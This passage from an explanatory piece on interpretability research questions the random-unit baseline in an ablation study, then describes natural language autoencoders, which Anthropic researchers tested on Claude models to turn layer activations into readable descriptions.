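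They conclude that switching off random units from the same layers doesn't reproduce these effects, but their figures leave room for doubt. For random units, they list 0.482 on trivia and 0.504 on biomedical questions. If these are accuracies, switching off these units lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in one case and raised it by 1.8 in the other. Changes of that size make it hard to attribute a fall of 0.9 points to anything special about the selected units.

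### Describing a whole layer

OpenAI's weight-sparse research analyses units, attention channels and individual connections. Recent work on Anthropic's models instead describes all of a layer's activations at once. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) presents the natural language autoencoder, a method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One language model turns the activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. The description replaces the sparse autoencoder's list of active features, so researchers don't have to name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

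Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found the descriptions readable and informative. But the descriptions sometimes contain false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training doesn't make these less common. A researcher can catch these errors by reading the text, but would need a separate experiment to catch a false claim about what the model was going to do next.
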